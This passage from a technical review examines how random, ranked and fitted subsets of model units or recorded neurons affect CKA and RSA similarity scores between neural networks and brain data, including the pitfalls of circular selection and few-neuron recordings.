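with $D$ the effective dimension of the model layer. A subset with a part-whole score of 0.95, taken from a layer that scores 0.50 with the brain, should therefore score about 0.475. The geometric limits alone would have allowed anything from 0.20 to 0.75. Single draws scatter around the expected value, but random sampling doesn't favor either direction beyond this reduction.

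A few hundred random units of a model can therefore reproduce its full score with a brain area for reasons unrelated to the brain. The same would happen with any fixed target, including a poor one, as long as $D$ is small compared with $k$.

The reduction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one layer has a full model-brain CKA of 0.50 and an effective dimension of 100, while another has a CKA of 0.45 and an effective dimension of 10. With 100 random units from each, the expected scores are 0.35 and 0.43. A researcher who subsamples all models to the same number of units to make the comparison fair would prefer the wrong layer here.

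The same reasoning partly applies to RSA. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum over units, so a random subset of units estimates every squared distance without bias, up to a common scale. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) note in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* that their sampling theory for CKA also applies to RSA if RSA includes the centering step. Rank correlation has no such simple formula. Sampling shifts each distance slightly, and two distances change order only if they were already close. RSA scores should therefore change little for stimulus sets with large gaps between small and large distances, and change more when many distances are nearly tied. Near-ties could explain why 100 retinal neurons reached a CKA of 0.97 but an RSA score of only 0.89, though nobody has tested this explanation on those recordings.

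### Few stimuli

Centered responses to $n$ stimuli span at most $n-1$ dimensions, so $D$ cannot exceed $n-1$. In the recordings that Bertram and colleagues analyzed, this limit is 47 for the retina and V1, 39 for the Allen gratings and 155 for the movie scenes. Even if the retinal responses were spread evenly over all 47 dimensions, 57 random neurons of equal strength would score about 0.75.

However, the number of stimuli only sets a limit. Subsets of 100 neurons reproduced the geometry of the movie better than that of the gratings, although the movie had four times as many conditions. Bertram and colleagues chose those subsets for coverage, so the formula for random units doesn't strictly apply, but a lower effective dimension for the movie would explain the result. Neighboring scenes in a 30-second clip look much alike, and any slow rise or fall in the whole population's activity over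 the clip adds one strong component that almost every neuron shares.

A small stimulus set also lowers the measured value of $D$ well before it reaches the limit. Chun and colleagues found that for $n$ stimuli and $N$ units, with response patterns of roughly uniform size,

$$\frac{1}{D_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{D_\infty} ,$$

where $D_\infty$ is the effective dimension with unlimited stimuli and units. The smallest of the three numbers has the most influence, as with electrical resistors in parallel. For a population with $D_\infty = 100$, a recording of 1,139 neurons and 48 stimuli would give a measured value of about 32. With 2,000 stimuli it would be about 88, and the number of random neurons needed for a score of 0.95 would almost triple, from roughly 280 to 800 before the correction for a finite population.

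The measured $D$ is the right value for predicting a sweep on existing data, since the sweep uses the same stimuli. Predicting what a larger stimulus set would require takes an estimate of $D_\infty$. Chun and colleagues estimate it by averaging only the products of responses in which no stimulus or unit occurs twice, since repeats cause the bias. Two presentations of each stimulus are enough to correct for measurement noise as well. Independent noise in each unit spreads variance over many weak dimensions, so it usually raises the measured $D$ and makes small subsets look worse than they would with clean data.

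In real recordings too, using few stimuli can keep CKA above zero even when responses are unrelated. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that shuffling neural data, so that responses no longer matched their stimuli, did not drastically change the uncorrected score. Only the version of CKA that corrects for the number of stimuli distinguished true alignment from shuffled data.

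### Broad categories

Responses to a thousand pictures can have a low effective dimension if the pictures fall into a few categories. We can write the response matrix as $X = M + W$, where each row of $M$ is the mean response pattern for the category of the picture in that row, and $W$ holds the deviations from these means. With $m$ categories, the centered means span at most $m-1$ dimensions, however many pictures there are. If the categories are well separated, these dimensions contain most of the variance.

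Suppose that differences between ten categories account for 80% of the variance, spread evenly over nine dimensions, and that differences within categories account for the other 20%, spread evenly over 500 dimensions. Then $D$ is 14, and about 120 random units of equal strength reach a part-whole CKA of 0.95. If we use pictures from only one category, and there are enough of them to span the 500 dimensions, the category means drop out and $D$ becomes 500. Reaching 0.95 then takes about 4,600 units, and the original 120 would score 0.44. Those 120 units capture very little of the differences within categories, but they still score about 0.95 on the mixed set because they capture the differences between categories.

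An entry in the Re-Align Challenge at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, used this property to lower CKA on purpose. The task was to find 1,000 images for which the representations of about 141 vision models would differ as much as possible. The score was 1 minus the mean CKA over all pairs of models. *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the entry, which led the ranking in February 2026. It started with 6,250 photographs of 118 dog breeds and 7 kinds of wild canid, then used a search to select the 1,000 that minimized the mean CKA among 25 stand-in models. It scored 0.554, which means a mean CKA of about 0.45.

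*Dogs aren't Cars*, an account of the same strategy, concludes that CKA combines agreement about categories with agreement about individual stimuli, and that category agreement dominates whenever the images span many categories. On broad image sets, the lowest-capacity models in the pool had the highest CKA with one another. The paper interprets this to mean that small models lack the capacity to represent anything beyond the category structure that every competent classifier learns.

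The evidence for the general point is good, but the figure of 0.45 overstates the effect of using only dog pictures, because the search also picked the dog pictures that divided the models most. Restricting the images to dogs removes the coarse categories, which have the largest contrasts. It does not remove category structure entirely, although *Dogs aren't Cars* describes it that way, because the breeds are themselves categories that many of these models learned to tell apart.

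These experiments compared different models with each other rather than subsets with their own layers, but they are relevant to subsets because the same large contrasts that raise scores between models also lower $D$. Someone who runs a sweep on a broad image set can repeat it within a single category without new recordings. The gap between the two curves shows how much the differences between categories raised the scores in the first sweep.

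### Dominant components

Even without categories, CKA gives the strongest principal components far more weight than their share of the variance. Kang and colleagues write the score as a sum over pairs of components, one from each system. Each term is the squared overlap of the two components multiplied by both their eigenvalues, with the eigenvalues scaled to unit length. Weak components add almost nothing to this sum. A small sample of units also recovers these components worst, because its estimates mix them together.

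If the eigenvalues fall as $1/i^2$, the first component holds 61% of the variance but contributes 92% of the squared length of the kernel matrix. The effective dimension is only 2.5, however many components follow, and 14 random units of equal strength are enough for a part-whole CKA of 0.95. In *Geometric Stability*, Raju (2026) deleted the first component from simulated data with this spectrum, and CKA with the original fell from 1 to 0.27, even though all the other components remained.

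Model-brain scores also appear to depend on a small number of dimensions. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 principal components from vision networks that differed in random starting weights, architecture or training task. They used regression to measure how well each of the other networks in a set could predict a component, and defined the component's universality as the median of these scores. Most components were specific to one network, but a small minority could be predicted from nearly all the others. These were also the components best predicted by brain activity, recorded with fMRI in eight people who each viewed the same 872 photographs.

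Chen and Bonner then ran ordinary RSA between the networks and visual cortex, choosing each network's best layer on one set of images and scoring it on another. They repeated the analysis after reducing each network to its 10 most universal dimensions, and again with only 5. The scores barely changed, and in all three sets of trained networks they rose slightly.

This reduction differs from dropping units because each dimension is a weighted mixture of all the units in a layer. Chen and Bonner also selected the dimensions for universality, not at random, after pooling the responses over image positions, which discards spatial detail. Their result therefore shows that a few dimensions account for the RSA score, but it doesn't establish whether a small subset of units is enough. Sampling theory extends the result to random subsets of units only if those dimensions are strong and spread over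 many units, because then almost any random subset will capture them.

Universal dimensions tend to have high variance, but variance alone doesn't explain their universality, since some of the top ten components in a layer were as idiosyncratic as components ranked in the hundreds. Among networks that differed only in their starting weights, the rank correlation between universality and similarity to the brain was 0.61, and it fell to 0.29 after Chen and Bonner controlled for a component's rank. In the late layers of networks trained on different tasks, the most universal dimensions grouped photographs into people, animals, food and sports. The dominant components for natural images therefore partly correspond to broad categories. Chen and Bonner stress that networks still differed considerably in their RSA scores, so sharing these dimensions doesn't make all networks equally good models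 of visual cortex.

### When random units fail

Everything so far depends on the geometry being spread across the units. Rotating the unit axes can concentrate the geometry in a few units without changing the full kernel matrix.

Rotating a population onto its principal axes is the extreme case. Each new unit carries only one component, so the units are uncorrelated and have very unequal strengths. The sampling dimension $D_s$ then equals $N$, its largest possible value, however small $D$ is. The squared part-whole CKA of $k$ random units averages exactly $k/N$. If one component dominates, the CKA of a random half of the units is close to 1 when the half includes that component and close to 0 otherwise.

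A random rotation has the opposite effect because it makes every new unit a mixture of all the components. The strengths even out, and $D_s$ comes to about $D + 2$, close to the equal-strength case. Real populations can lie anywhere between these extremes, and we can't tell where from any whole-population score.

Raju devised a measure for this, called Shesha. It splits the units at random into two halves, computes an RDM from each half using cosine distances, and takes Spearman's correlation between the two RDMs. The score is the average over many splits, usually 30. A score near 1 means the two halves order the distances in almost the same way, and a score near 0 means their orderings are almost unrelated.

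One of Raju's examples, restated with the four pictures used earlier, has four units. Units 1 and 3 both respond with 2 to the dog and the cat and with −2 to the car and the truck. Units 2 and 4 both respond with 1 to the dog and the car and with −1 to the cat and the truck. There are three ways to split the four units into pairs. Two of them put one unit of each kind in each half, and the correlation between the halves is 1. The third puts both units of one kind in the same half, and the correlation is −0.5. Shesha is the average over the three splits, 0.5. Rotating the axes can put the entire contrast between animals and vehicles in one unit and the entire contrast between dog or car and cat or truck in another. The other two units are then silent and drop out. The distances between the pictures don't change, but only one split is now possible, so Shesha is −0.5.

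The effect is just as large in a bigger simulation. Raju generated 200 stimuli from five underlying variables and mixed these into 64 units with a little noise, which gave a Shesha of 0.903. Rotating the data onto its principal axes lowered Shesha to −0.008, while CKA between the two versions was 1.000. After the rotation, five units held nearly all the signal. A typical half contained two or three of them, so the two halves carried information about different variables.

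This matters for anyone who stores recordings or activations as principal components to save space. When Raju reduced image representations to 300 components, CKA with the original was 0.972, but Shesha fell from 0.73 to −0.14. A random-subset sweep has to use the original units, because a sweep on the compressed data would make the population look as if it had no redundancy, when the compression had only rearranged it.

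Trained networks vary widely in how evenly they spread their geometry across units. Raju computed Shesha for 170 pretrained vision models on six image collections and asked whether it was just another measure of effective dimension. Models with a higher effective dimension tended to have a lower Shesha, with an average rank correlation of −0.36. Sampling theory predicts a negative correlation, because representations with more dimensions need larger samples of units. It is reasonable that the correlation is modest, since models also differ in width and in how unequal their units are.

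DINOv2, a family of image models trained without labels, had the lowest Shesha (0.37) and the highest effective dimension (99) of 36 model families on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On satellite images, its Shesha was 0.95, near the top of the ranking, and its effective dimension was 16. The same models can therefore look highly redundant or barely redundant, depending on the images.

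DINOv2 could support reliable classification despite its low Shesha. Raju trained linear probes on 100 random halves of each model's units. On photographs of flowers, DINOv2 had the lowest Shesha of any model family, but the accuracy of its probes varied the least from half to half. How well a representation suited the task predicted the probes' reliability more consistently than Shesha did. When suitability for the task was held constant, a higher Shesha went with steadier accuracy on all six image collections except the flowers.

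## How the choice of units changes the result

Sampling theory predicts the score of a random subset, but researchers often choose units deliberately, and then a subset's size is a poor guide to its score. In the example of four pictures, unit A responds most strongly and separates animals from vehicles. On its own, it has a part-whole CKA of 0.97 and an RSA score of 0.85. Unit C on its own has a CKA of 0.19 and an RSA score of −0.43.

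Selecting units at random tests how evenly the population's geometry is spread across them. Ranking units by a response property, such as strength, tests whether units with that property reproduce the geometry. Fitting the selection to brain or behavioral data tests whether any subset of the layer matches those data better than the whole layer does. A finding that 5% of units are enough therefore means something different under each method, even if the scores are equal.

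### Ranking neurons by their responses

In their sweep of mouse recordings, Bertram and colleagues ranked neurons by five properties:

| Property | Computation |
|---|---|
| Response curvature | How far the early part of the smoothed response departs from a straight line |
| Stability | How little the response changes from one moment to the next late in the stimulus |
| Classifiability | Variance across stimuli of the average response in the last ten time bins |
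| Orientation selectivity | An index of how strongly the neuron prefers some orientations to others |
| First-component contribution | Size of the neuron's loading on the first principal component of the population's responses |

For each property, they selected neurons from the top of the ranking and, separately, from the bottom. Including random selection, this made eleven procedures. They skipped orientation selectivity for the natural movie because the movie has no set of directions to compare.

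Curvature and stability describe the shape of a response over time, so they may be only weakly related to RSA and CKA scores for time-averaged responses. Classifiability is the variance of a neuron's late responses across stimuli, computed without a classifier, and high-variance neurons account for most of the kernel matrix. A neuron's loading on the first component is its weight in that component, and it is proportional to the standard deviation of the neuron's responses times their correlation with the component. The neurons with the highest loadings therefore have responses that vary widely and follow the population's main direction of variation.

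Bertram and colleagues compared subsets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the neurons from the top and bottom of the first-component ranking. They did this for the retina, V1 and the Allen recordings from V1, with both the gratings and the movie. Subsets from the top largely recovered the full population's scores on all eight metrics, and even 1% of the neurons could be enough. Subsets of the same size from the bottom scored much lower. At 5%, the gap was widest for RSA and CKA. Neither the top nor the bottom subsets were a cross-section of the population, because the neurons within each subset responded similarly.

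### Why the first component matters so much

Neurons with similar responses can reproduce the CKA of a varied population if one component dominates it. Let $a_1$ be the first component's pattern over the stimuli, scaled to unit length, and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of the full kernel matrix $K$. If the neurons in a subset vary only along this component, their kernel matrix is a multiple of $a_1a_1^\top$, and their part-whole score is

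$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{a_1^\top K a_1}{\lVert K\rVert} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}} .$$

Neurons with no loading on the component can score at most

$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{\lambda_1^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}} .$$

If the eigenvalues fall as $1/i^2$, a subset with only the first component scores 0.96, which one suitable neuron can achieve. A subset without that component cannot exceed 0.28, however many neurons it has. But if ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, a subset with only the first component scores 0.32, and a subset without it can reach 0.95. The large gap in the mouse recordings therefore suggests that one component, or a few, dominated the responses to these stimuli.

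Rank-based RSA has no such formula, but the largest distances between stimuli mostly reflect the dominant component. Those distances therefore tend to still rank highest when computed from only the neurons that carry it.

Two details complicate this explanation. First, Bertram and colleagues computed the first component from responses over time, whereas RSA and CKA used averages. Part of the component may therefore be a rise and fall in activity that all stimuli share, which would disappear from the centered averages. Second, a neuron can have a low loading because its tuning differs from the majority's or because it hardly responds. The bottom subsets probably contain both kinds, and averages from barely responding neurons are mostly noise. Comparing top and bottom subsets with equal response strength would separate the effect of tuning from the effect of weak responses.

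### Ranking by response strength alone

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image–Neural Latent Representation Alignment*, ranked mouse V1 neurons by the size of their responses. They used recordings of about 10,000 neurons per mouse responding to 2,800 images. They trained two networks together, one that converts an image into a 16-by-64 map and one that converts the V1 response into a map of the same size. Training made the two maps similar if they came from the same image and dissimilar if they came from different images.

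They then produced the neural map from only part of the population and compared it with the full population's map using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 when they are identical. In four mice, the most responsive 12% of neurons, or about 1,200 cells, were enough on average to reach an SSIM of at least 0.9. Random subsets, averaged over ten draws at each size, had to be much larger to reach the same score.

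This 12% is not comparable with the 5% from the retina and V1 recordings, because SSIM compares two maps of the same image, whereas RSA and CKA compare relations between images. The network also favors strongly responding neurons because it multiplies each neuron's response by a learned vector, so a neuron with a response near zero adds little to the map, whatever its tuning. Still, the difference between ranked and random subsets fits sampling theory, in which more random units are needed when response strengths are unequal. Wang and colleagues conclude that a small group of highly responsive neurons drives the alignment. Their result shows that this group is nearly sufficient, but testing whether it is also necessary would require removing the top 12% and keeping the other 88%.

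Artificial networks also have many units that contribute little. Truong and Hasson (2022), in *Using deep neural networks for modeling representational spaces*, studied units whose output is zero for most images. Such units were common but had very little effect on the network's own similarity structure. Removing most of them did not worsen the prediction of human similarity judgments, and sometimes improved it. Selecting units by a ranking that uses no human data can therefore improve a model's match with human judgments.

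### Fitting the selection to a target

Tarigopula, Fairhall and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of behavioral and neural similarity spaces using pruned DNNs*, used human judgments to decide which units to keep. They worked with the 4,096 units in the penultimate layer of VGG-19, an image classifier, and with six sets of 120 images. People had rated the similarity of every pair of images within a set. The score was $R^2$, the share of variance in the ratings that the network's similarities account for. The pruning algorithm has five steps:

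1. Compute the match between the layer's similarity table and the human one, using all units.
2. Remove one unit, recompute the match and put the unit back. Repeat for every unit.
3. Rank the units by how much the match fell when they were absent. Units whose removal improved the match come last.
4. Start again from an empty set, add units in ranked order and compute the match after each addition.
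5. Keep the set that gave the best match.

Tarigopula and colleagues ran these steps on 96 images and scored the result on the other 24, rotating through five such splits. The table shows the average $R^2$ on the images not used for selection. The reweighted version is an earlier method that keeps every unit and fits a weight to each with ridge regression.

| Image set | Units kept | Whole layer | Reweighted layer | Pruned layer |
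|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 807 (20%) | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Automobiles | 647 (16%) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Fruits | 563 (14%) | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Furniture | 557 (14%) | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Vegetables | 605 (15%) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Mixed | 830 (20%) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

In all six sets, a selected subset of about a fifth of the layer's units or fewer predicted the ratings of new images better than the whole layer did. Random subsets would not be expected to do this, because sampling noise lowers their average score.

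Pruning is a crude form of reweighting in which every weight is 0 or 1. It beat ridge regression on all six image sets, and adding regression weights after pruning made the predictions worse. Tarigopula and colleagues infer that the relevant units already have the right relative strength and that irrelevant units dilute them. Regression may instead overfit because it has only 96 images to learn from. However, one of their controls counts against overfitting. They applied regression to random subsets of the same size as the pruned ones, and for most image sets, at least one regression method improved predictions.

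Other sets of units also work besides the one the algorithm keeps. Step 2 tests each unit while all the others are present, so two units that duplicate each other get similar ranks, and the algorithm may keep both. A slower algorithm, which recalculates the effect of each remaining unit after every removal, used 400 units instead of 800 and reached nearly the same accuracy for animals. The number of units kept therefore depends partly on the algorithm.

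A fitted subset may also be a biased sample of what the layer represents. VGG-19 still classified 56–66% of new photographs correctly after pruning, compared with 74.5% before. But pruning it to fit the animal ratings shifted its mistakes toward animal labels. Among badly misclassified images that did not show an animal, the original network labeled 5% as animals and the pruned network labeled 30%.

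Tarigopula and colleagues also pruned the network to match RDMs from fMRI recordings of visual areas. This improved predictions for new images and in some cases revealed a match that the whole layer didn't show. A low score for a whole layer therefore doesn't rule out a better match in some of its units.

### Different targets keep different units

Flechas Manrique, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Interpretability using Human Similarity Judgements to Prune Word Embeddings*, applied the same algorithm to GloVe, which represents each word by 300 numbers, or features. They pruned the features to match human similarity ratings, separately for each of eight categories, including sports, birds and furniture. This kept roughly 20% to 40% of the features. In all eight categories, pruning improved predictions for words that weren't used to select the features, though the gain for fruit was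 not statistically significant.

Pruning kept different features for different categories. No feature survived in more than six of the eight categories, and 220 of the 300 survived in three or fewer. This is a reason not to treat a pruned set as the human-like part of a model, since the set that works for birds may not work for furniture.

In *Explaining Human Comparisons Using Alignment-Importance Heatmaps*, Truong, Pesenti and Hasson (2024) removed whole feature maps, each of which holds the output of one image filter at every position. They used the 512 maps in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and tested two versions of the network trained on different photographs. Pruning improved predictions for all six image sets in both versions. In seven of the twelve cases, the best subset contained at least half of the maps, so the improvement doesn't require a small subset. The importance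 of each map again depended on the image set. Similar maps were important for fruits and vegetables, but for most other pairs of image sets the correlation in importance was between −0.2 and 0.2.

### How far selection can move a model-brain score

For a given part-whole CKA, the triangle inequality limits how far selection can move a subset's model-brain CKA from the whole layer's. Where the subset falls within those limits depends on how it departs from the layer. Let $r$ be the subset's part-whole CKA and $s$ the whole layer's CKA with the brain. Scale the three kernel matrices to length 1. The subset's matrix is then $r$ times the layer's plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder $U$, and the brain's is $s$ times the layer's plus $\sqrt{1-s^2}$ times a remainder $V$. Both remainders have length 1 and are perpendicular to the layer's matrix, so

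$$\mathrm{CKA}(\text{subset, brain}) = rs + t\,\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{1-s^2}, \qquad t = \langle U, V\rangle .$$

The number $t$ lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the subset differs from the layer in the same direction as the brain does.

These bounds on $t$ are another way to state the triangle inequality, which applies because the arccosine of CKA is a distance, as Williams and colleagues proved. For random subsets, $t$ is near 0 on average. If the whole layer has a model-brain CKA of 0.40, the limits and the expected scores of random subsets are:

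| Part-whole CKA | Lower limit | Random subsets | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.93 |

Fitted selection searches for units that make $t$ positive, whereas ranked selection can raise or lower $t$. For example, selecting the neurons with the highest loadings on the first component increases that component's share of the kernel matrix, which raises $t$ if the brain data have the same component and lowers it if they don't.

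A real subset may not reach these limits, because dropping units cannot produce an arbitrary geometry. But to raise a model-brain CKA from 0.40 to 0.80, a subset must have a part-whole CKA of 0.87 or less. A fitted subset that matches the brain far better than the whole layer does is therefore a poor stand-in for the layer.

The limits also hold for RSA scores that use Spearman's correlation, provided the scores are first converted to angles, because this correlation is the cosine of the angle between two lists of centered ranks. Williams and colleagues used a standard version of RSA without this conversion and found violations of the triangle inequality in 14 of 1,128 pairs of mouse brain regions.

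### Circular selection

Selection is circular when a researcher uses the same data to choose the units and to score them. Some units match the target by chance in those data, and selection favors them, so the final score overstates the similarity.

Bao and Hasson (2024), in *Identifying and Interpreting Non-Aligned Human Conceptual Representations Using Language Modeling*, report results from the same pruning method with and without this error. They used GloVe and similarity ratings of verbs from 24 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people. Each category had about 15 verbs. For verbs such as "buzz" and "beep", all 300 features had a rank correlation of 0.10 with the blind group's ratings. Pruning to 32 features raised the correlation to 0.60 on the same verbs. In a second analysis, they left out one verb at a time, chose features using the others, and scored only the pairs that included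 the missing verb. The correlation was then 0.09, compared with 0.08 for random sets of the same size.

A rough calculation shows how chance can produce such a high score. Fifteen verbs give 105 pairs, and over that many pairs a feature unrelated to the ratings typically correlates with them at about 0.1 in either direction. Out of 300 such features, the 32 with the highest correlations average about 0.17. Adding them reinforces the small part that each shares with the ratings, while the rest partly cancels. If the features are independent, their sum correlates with the ratings at about 0.7. The score of 0.60 is therefore no evidence of a real match.

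Pruning did produce a real improvement for verbs of touch, such as "pat" and "rub", so the problem is more with the scoring than with the pruning. For the blind group, pruning raised the correlation on left-out verbs from 0.16 to 0.40, while random sets of the same size reached 0.19.

Bao and Hasson acknowledge that fitting all the ratings at once may count as overfitting, and they did it deliberately to find the features that best describe each group. But they also compare these fits with a noise ceiling. For verbs of light emission, such as "glow", they report correlations of 0.85 for sighted and 0.88 for blind participants, close to the ceilings of 0.91 and 0.93. The correlations on verbs left out of the fit were much lower, at 0.54 and 0.62, and only held-out scores like these should be compared with a noise ceiling.

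### Holding out stimuli

The remedy is to choose units with one set of stimuli and score them with another. For similarity tables, the researcher has to hold out whole stimuli, because a random split of the pairs puts nearly every stimulus in both sets. For example, 120 images form 7,140 pairs. Tarigopula and colleagues selected units with the 4,560 pairs among 96 images, tested them on the 276 pairs among the other 24, and left out the 2,304 pairs that combine an image from each group.

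Truong and colleagues split the pairs instead. With 80% of the pairs in the training set, each image appears in about 95 training pairs, so their test shows that the selection works for new comparisons between familiar images but is weaker evidence about new images. Flechas Manrique and colleagues left out one word at a time, which falls between these two designs because every test pair combines a new word with a familiar one.

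Every decision that uses the target must be made before the test, including the number of units, the layer and the selection strategy. Otherwise the researcher can introduce circularity by trying many strategies and reporting the best. The best-strategy curves from the mouse recordings are a mild case, since they show the highest-scoring of eleven procedures. The selected subset should also be compared with the whole layer and with random subsets of the same size, all scored on the held-out stimuli. Comparing it with the whole layer shows whether selection helped, and comparing it with the random subsets shows whether the choice of units mattered or only their number.

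### Localizers

Brain-imaging researchers often avoid circularity with a localizer, a separate scan that identifies a region by its response to a simple contrast. For example, they define a face region as the voxels that respond more to faces than to objects, then measure that region's responses in other scans. The same procedure can be used to select model units.

In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) identified face-selective units in Topo-Omni, a model of vision, hearing and language whose units lie on a single simulated sheet of cortex. They used localizer stimuli that Marvi and colleagues (2025) published for human fMRI, selecting the units with half of the runs and measuring their responses with the other half. Across ten stimulus categories, the average response of these 339 units correlated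 at 0.88 with that of the human fusiform face area.

Separate runs keep noise from inflating this correlation, but the selection rule still affects it. The rule requires a stronger response to faces than to objects, and both are among the ten categories. Some of the agreement therefore follows from how face-selective units are defined, so the other eight categories are the stronger test.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localizers to choose units for predicting brain responses. For each model, they kept the 10% of units whose selectivity best matched the regions the localizers define. They then used regression to predict held-out fMRI responses to photographs in twelve visual regions. Scores were almost the same for Topo-Omni, for a version trained without the spatial objective, and for the original network. The differences were statistically significant in only one region, where they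 were at most 0.005. The comparison is fair because all three models went through the same selection, but it doesn't show how much the localizer itself contributed. Testing a random 10% of each model's units could show that.

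## Scores from brains in which few neurons were recorded

In the subset tests so far, an analyst drew a subset of units from a larger population and could compare it with the full population. A brain recording is also a small subset, but nobody can compare it with the rest of the brain area. Kang and colleagues, for example, compared models with macaque secondary visual cortex (V2) using data from 103 of the area's many millions of neurons.

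The sampling formula for random units also applies when the sampled units are neurons in a brain. If V2 had an effective dimension of 100 for the stimuli, a model whose geometry exactly matched that of the whole area would have an expected CKA of only about 0.71 with 103 random V2 neurons.

### How sampling mixes eigenvectors

Kang and colleagues explain this loss one component at a time. Each eigenvector of the kernel matrix is a pattern over the stimuli, such as high values for animals and low values for vehicles, and its eigenvalue is the strength of that pattern. Sampling neurons adds random errors to the kernel matrix, which rotate the eigenvectors into one another. An eigenvector rotates more when its eigenvalue is closer to the others. If the eigenvalues fall as $i^{-1.2}$, the first two are 1 and 0.44, but the tenth and eleventh are 0.063 and 0.056. Each weak eigenvector in the sample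 is therefore a mixture of many eigenvectors in the area, an effect called delocalization.

In the simplest case, one eigenvalue is larger than the others, which are all equal. If it exceeds a threshold that depends on the ratio of stimuli to neurons, the corresponding eigenvector of the sample still points roughly in the direction of the true eigenvector. Below the threshold, it matches the true eigenvector no better than a random direction would.

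Three tables of squared inner products describe the effect:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\,\langle u_i, \tilde u_j\rangle^2, \qquad M_{ia} = \mathbb{E}\,\langle u_i, w_a\rangle^2, \qquad \tilde M_{ia} = \langle \tilde u_i, w_a\rangle^2 .$$

Here $u_i$ is an eigenvector from the sampled neurons, $\tilde u_j$ is one from the whole area, $w_a$ is one from the model, and the averages run over random samples of neurons. $Q$ shows how well the sample preserves the area's eigenvectors. $M$ is the overlap between sample and model, and $\tilde M$ is the overlap between area and model, which the researcher wants to know. If the recording contains every unit of the model layer, the three are related by

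$$M = Q\tilde M .$$

Each row of $Q$ sums to 1, so any overlap an eigenvector loses with its true counterpart goes to other eigenvectors. Suppose the model has the area's fifth eigenvector exactly, but the sample's fifth eigenvector is half that eigenvector and half a blend of patterns the model lacks. The measured overlap is then 0.5 instead of 1.

This lowers two scores. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for weighted sums of units in each system that correlate as strongly as possible. Kang and colleagues use a truncated form that keeps the top ten components of each system and counts them equally, whereas CKA weights each overlap by the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the sample and $\mu_a$ of the model:

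$$\mathrm{CCA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{a=1}^{10} M_{ia}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,a}\lambda_i\,\mu_a\,M_{ia}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_a\mu_a^2}} .$$

Kang and colleagues tested their theory on two networks that differed only in their starting weights, treating one as the brain and sampling its units. The measured CKA closely matched the theory's predictions. It fell when they raised the number of images from 50 to 500 and kept the number of units fixed, because a larger stimulus set has a higher measured effective dimension, so the same number of neurons captures less of the geometry.

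The theory models a recording as a set of random mixtures of all the neurons instead of a selection of individual ones, which spreads the geometry evenly across the measurements. Real neurons differ in response strength, so a recording of the same size can lose more of the geometry than the theory predicts.

### Estimating the score for the whole area

Kang and colleagues reverse this calculation to estimate the score that the whole area would have:

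1. Assume that the area's eigenvalues follow a power law, $\tilde\lambda_i \propto i^{-1-\delta}$, and find the $\delta$ that best explains the eigenvalues of the recording.
2. Use random matrix theory to compute $Q$ from this spectrum, the number of stimuli and the number of neurons.
3. Find the table $\tilde M$, with every entry between 0 and 1, for which $Q\tilde M$ comes closest to the measured $M$.
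4. Compute the score from $\tilde M$ and the estimated eigenvalues.

Step 3 needs a search because $Q$ has no usable inverse unless the neurons greatly outnumber the stimuli. No calculation can separate eigenvectors once they have blended, so the method recovers only the first few, which contribute most to CKA. The method also assumes that averaging over trials has removed most of the measurement noise, and it has to use the $M$ from a single recording, which varies around the expected value even when there are many stimuli.

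In simulations with a true score of 1, the estimate was close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. For the V2 test, Kang and colleagues cut the recording from 103 neurons to the equivalent of 20 and compared it with 32 vision models. The estimated scores were consistently higher than the raw scores. This is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because a correction for underestimation will usually raise scores, and nobody knows the true score for V2.

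A better check is whether the estimate stays the same as neurons are added. Kang and colleagues tried this with 168 neurons from macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex and the last convolutional layer of a WideResNet50, using 3,200 images. With a few hundred images, the estimate was fairly stable. With many more images, it still rose as neurons were added, so the correction was incomplete.

### Whether sampling reverses the ranking of models

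Sampling few neurons can reverse the ranking of two models as well as lower both scores, as Kang and colleagues showed in a simulation. One model shared mainly the brain's first three eigenvectors, and the other mainly the next three. The second model had the higher CCA with the full population. But with 200 stimuli and 30 neurons, the fourth to sixth eigenvectors blended more than the first three, and the second model scored lower than the first.

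This reversal depends on CCA weighting strong and weak components equally. CKA would have scored the other model higher from the start. If eigenvalues fall as $i^{-1.2}$ and each shared component matches perfectly and has the same rank in model and brain, the first three components contribute about 18 times as much to CKA as the next three.

More generally, random sampling of brain neurons should not reverse CKA rankings on average. Let $x_u$ be the centered responses of recorded neuron $u$, $\hat K$ the average kernel matrix of the $k$ recorded neurons, and $L_m$ the kernel matrix of model $m$. Then

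$$\mathrm{CKA}_m = \frac{1}{\lVert\hat K\rVert}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{u=1}^{k}\frac{x_u^\top L_m\,x_u}{\lVert L_m\rVert} .$$

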